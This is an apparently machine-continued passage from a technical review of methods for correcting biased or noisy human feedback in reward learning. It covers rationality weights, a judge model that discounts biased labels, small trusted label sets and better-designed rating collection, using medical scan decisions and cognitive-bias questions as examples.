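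The fitted β can also help the learner choose whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable, but comparisons gave more when people were unreliable, because a very noisy person who can do anything will often do something uninformative. In a study with seven people, where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons.

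Asking people to pursue a reward function that isn't their own is awkward outside a laboratory. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) avoids this by estimating raters' relative reliability together with the values they share. If one doctor scans 73% of patients with p = 0.2 and another scans 62%, their log-odds of scanning are 1 and 0.5. If the doctors have the same values and differ only in noise, the first doctor's log-odds will also be twice the second's for every other kind of patient. An anchored doctor who halves every risk breaks this pattern, because their log-odds are 0 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.4, while an unbiased doctor's are 1 and 3.

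*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, treats choosing which rater to ask about each comparison as an experimental design problem. The gain could be large, because when two options are nearly equal in value, an answer from a rater with twice the β carries about four times the information.

However, a rater can be consistently wrong. Suppose three of four doctors share a bias that makes a scan for a patient with p = 0.2 seem worth −1 instead of 1. They scan 27% of such patients, and the fourth doctor scans 73%. If the learner assumes that all four share values and that no β is negative, its best fit is that scanning is harmful and that the fourth doctor chooses at random. It would then send its questions to the three biased doctors.

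### Lowering the weight of a single label

Horter and colleagues vary β from one label to the next. A language model acting as judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore had a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05.

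They tested this on questions written to provoke known biases. A typical one describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. For each question, they took one sound answer and one biased answer, and created three labels marking the biased answer as better for every one marking the sound answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model.

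On 2,900 test questions, the language model trained with varying β chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time. The same model before any of this training scored 42.4%, and after training with β fixed at 1 it scored 1.8%. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or assigning it at random, did no better. The advantage persisted when they changed the proportion of biased labels:

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β varied by label |
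|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The smaller dataset had 205 questions, of which only 21 were for testing. The corrected model scored 49.2% on this dataset, far above the 9 to 10% with fixed β but about the same as guessing between two answers. Its 8.3-point lead over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

No human rater produced these labels. Every pair also contained one answer known to be sound and one known to be biased, which is much tidier than ordinary preference data, where both answers may be reasonable or both poor.

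The results also depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, varying β raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points over fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues report that the method tolerates a noisier judge, but they tested this only by recalculating the weights, without retraining the models.

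On the larger dataset's validation questions, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it on the types it consistently got wrong. On the smaller dataset, a stronger judge was right 98.0% of the time. Both judges were right more often than the models trained with their help when three-quarters of the training labels were biased. The comparisons with fixed and random β do not show whether the simulated human labels added anything to the judge's verdicts.

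### Why biased labels need less than a third of the weight

A short calculation explains why no constant β could help. Let d be the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the sound one. Give the biased labels a rationality parameter β_b and the sound labels β_s. With three biased labels for every sound one, the reward model is trained to minimise

−3 log σ(β_b d) − log σ(−β_s d)

If both parameters equal β, the minimum is where σ(βd) = 3/4, which gives d = (log 3)/β. This is positive for any β, so the biased answer always gets the higher reward, and lowering β widens the gap.

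If the two parameters differ, the slope of the loss at d = 0 is (β_s − 3β_b)/2. The loss has a single minimum, which is at a negative d exactly when this slope is positive. The sound answer therefore gets the higher reward only if β_b is less than a third of β_s. With five biased labels for each sound one, β_b must be less than a fifth of β_s.

| β of the biased labels, when the sound labels have β = 1 | Inferred chance that a rater with β = 1 prefers the sound answer |
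|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 84% |

The judge can easily create such a difference because the formula for β is so steep. If it estimates D = 0.36 for the sound label and D = 0.44 for the biased ones, the β values are 0.77 and 0.23, a ratio of 0.30. A difference of eight percentage points between the judge's estimates is enough for the sound label to outweigh three biased human labels.

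The correction therefore comes from the judge's view of which answer is right, since the labels favour the biased answer by three to one and nothing else in the data contradicts them. A judge that shared the raters' bias would not treat their choices as doubtful, and one with a different bias could overrule sound labels.

An additional experiment on the smaller dataset fits this explanation. In it, β depended only on whether the question invited a bias, not on which answer the rater chose. Both kinds of label on a question therefore had the same β, and the more common kind still outweighed the other. The trained model gave 9.4% sound answers, compared with 9.9% for fixed β.

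Lowering β for a whole situation can work when the same values also guide choices in situations less affected by bias. Suppose half of the notes for patients with p = 0.2 mention heart failure, and the doctor scans 50% of the patients whose notes mention it and 73% of the rest. A learner that treats all the visits alike infers V = 7.4. If it sets β to 0.1 for the visits where the notes mention heart failure, it infers V = 9.9, because nearly all its evidence now comes from the other visits. Engineers still have to decide that the mention is an anchor and not a good reason to skip the scan, but they don't have to know how strong the anchor is.

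### Overruling the rater

A system that discounts people's stated preferences because they supposedly cannot mean them may be accused of paternalism. Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that they reinterpret feedback only where long-established psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They add that shortcuts that save people effort have no such use in a language model, and that users may accept the resulting biased answers without question.

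The reply is convincing for the Linda question, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability that most people would accept on reflection. It is weaker for anchoring, because experiments can show that people anchor in general but not that this doctor was wrong to take this nurse's note seriously. The judge has to decide that case by case, and if it mistakes a rater's unusual preference for a bias, the rater has no chance to object.

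Whether designers may overrule a judgement also depends on why they asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters may *extend* the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide *evidence* about some fact, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Designers then have to take the judgements into account but can discount unreliable ones. Or raters may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the people it affects. Designers who disagree with such a decision still have reason to follow it.

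Coyne recommends dividing a rating task into parts and choosing the appropriate role for each. The decision to scan a patient, for example, involves two questions. The chance of a clot is a question of fact on which a doctor gives evidence, so engineers can correct an anchored estimate without disrespecting anyone's values. How much radiation and delay a patient should accept to find a clot is a question of value, which patients or the public have a better claim to settle than a bias detector. A single "scan" or "don't scan" label mixes the two, so lowering its β discounts both.

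### A small trusted set and many biased labels

Engineers can also get the correction from people they trust. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a few trusted labels with many more cheap ones. The cheap labeller also labels the trusted cases, so the learner can measure how far the two sources differ.

The idea is easiest to follow with averages. Suppose a panel of specialists reviews 100 patients and recommends scans for 75% of them. The hospital's doctors recommended scans for 52% of the same patients, and for 50% of another 10,000. Write T for the panel's rate, F for the doctors' rate on the same 100 patients, and F′ for their rate on the other 10,000. The combined estimate is

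F + a(T − F) + b(F′ − F)

With a = b = 1, the formula gives 52 + 23 − 2 = 73%. The large record makes up for the chance that the 100 patients were slightly unusual, and the panel corrects the doctors' bias. Frankel and colleagues apply the same formula to the gradients used to train a model.

Earlier methods of this kind keep a at 1, which removes the bias on average but leaves much of the sampling error of the small trusted set. Letting a fall below 1 reduces that error and leaves a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the difference between the cheap and trusted sources. With n trusted labels and a very large number of cheap ones, the best compromise is

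a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the part of the variance in the trusted labels that the cheap labels cannot predict. If n = 100 and S = 0.2, a bias of 23 points calls for a = 0.96, so the learner corrects nearly all of it. A bias of two points calls for a = 0.17, because the panel's sampling error is then the larger problem. The algorithm tunes a and b during training.

In the hardest test, only 1% of the labels were trusted and the researchers had reversed 20% of the others at random. The resulting reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the best rival method and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

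Random reversals are not systematic errors, so Frankel and colleagues also used cheap labels from small AI models that disagreed with people mainly over features such as length and formatting. With 5% trusted labels, their method scored 76% and 78% with the two best of these models, compared with 66% for the trusted labels alone. But it also scored 71% with a randomly initialised model that agreed with people half the time. That model's labels contain no information about preferences, so something else must explain the five-point gain, which casts some doubt on gains of similar size elsewhere in the same test.

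These experiments treat human labels as the truth and AI labels as biased. To correct expert error, engineers would need trusted judgements that are better than ordinary expert ones, perhaps from rested specialists who have not seen the triage note and know each patient's outcome. If the specialists share the doctors' bias, T and F will agree and the method will not correct it. The trusted cases also have to be a random sample of all cases, because a panel that reviewed only obvious ones, where an anchor hardly matters, would underestimate B.

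### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Some errors arise because raters judge the result of a decision, while the learner treats their ratings as judgements of the decision itself. Suppose raters review the decision to scan a patient with p = 0.2, and the scan finds nothing. The decision was worth 1 on average, but its result was worth −1, the cost of the scan. Four out of five such scans find nothing, so the learner will conclude that most good scans were mistakes.

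In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters' judgements fit the preference model. People compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. One model assumed that they preferred the path that collected more reward, and another that they preferred the path whose decisions came closer to optimal. The researchers first taught everyone the true reward function, so they could tell how closely the answers followed each model.

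For both models, displaying the model's score next to each path moved people's preferences towards that model. Displaying the score is impossible in practice, because it depends on the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training people to calculate the score themselves also worked for both models, with ten people in each group.

When people moved to a new game, those trained to judge by collected reward continued to do so, but those trained to judge by quality of decisions did so no more than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the second group was tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a new game, and these participants did report more trouble focusing. Untrained people also already judged largely by quality of decisions, which left less room for improvement.

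Changing only the question takes much less work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards collected reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, but nine people per group were too few to rule out a modest effect.

Closer agreement with a model did not guarantee a better inferred reward. In the first training experiment, people trained to judge by collected reward followed the model that assumes such judgements more closely than untrained people did, but the learner did worse with their answers. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, under which different reward functions can be hard to tell apart.

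A clearer question could keep doctors from confusing the quality of a decision with its result. It would not correct an anchored estimate of risk, since a doctor trying to judge the decision's quality still relies on that estimate. Outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the true reward function, training also risks teaching raters the designers' values instead of explaining the question, and the increased agreement would look like success.

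### Designing the record

Several changes to how engineers collect judgements target particular errors:

| Step | Error it addresses | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some cases, with and without new wording | Unreliable answers and sensitivity to wording | A bias that the expert repeats every time |
| Randomise the order of cases | Influence of earlier cases, and fatigue that affects only certain cases | The average effect of fatigue |
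| Hide early cues until the expert has judged the case | Anchoring on those cues | Misjudged risks that have another cause |
| Record time and workload | Fatigue and overload, if the learner's model includes them | Unrecorded changes in the patients through the day |
| Record the place and sample several regions | Regional habits | Errors that experts share across the country |

Showing raters the same case twice mainly measures noise in their judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding reworded versions, because people may respond to the wording of a case as well as its content. In one of their datasets, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale although the two prompts meant the same thing. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and a score of zero to a similar request in different words.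 Neither kind of test catches raters who interpret a criterion differently but apply it consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still rate every repeated case consistently.

Randomising the order of cases makes comparisons between them fair, but it does not correct the average. Suppose a doctor judges half of the patients with p = 0.2 while rested and scans 73% of them, then judges the other half while tired and scans 62%. Random order gives every patient the same chance of being judged by a tired doctor, but the overall scan rate is still 68%, so a learner infers V = 8.7. Shorter sessions would reduce the error if fatigue is the cause.

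Hiding an informative cue deprives the doctor of useful evidence. A nurse's note, for example, may describe something the doctor would otherwise miss, so delaying the note is safer than removing it. The doctor can make a provisional decision, read the note and then revise the decision. The learner gets both judgements, and engineers can check against outcomes whether the revisions were improvements. However, asking for a provisional decision may change the final one, since people may be reluctant to contradict themselves.

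Varying the cue at random, as in the intervention on triage notes described earlier, lets a hospital measure anchoring as well as limit it. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of patients scanned from 73% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a hospital needs about 66 patients with each version of the note. Detecting the drop in the triage study, from 13.4% to 8.8%, would take about 730 with each version. Both figures assume independent decisions, so a hospital where a few doctors make most of the decisions would need more patients.

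Times, workloads and places are easy to record. Recording them does not in itself correct errors, but it lets a learner fit the models of fatigue and regional habit from the previous section and check whether it needs them. For language assistants, records of individual raters would also allow the causal test that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, but a company that stores only the majority label for each pair has discarded these records.

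Sampling several regions works best when the sample suits the question. To estimate clot risk, engineers should look for regions where doctors' estimates match the outcomes, even if those regions are unusual. To judge the value of finding a clot, engineers need a representative sample of the people the system will affect, according to Coyne's account of authority. Even a carefully balanced sample of cardiologists from every region would not represent those people.
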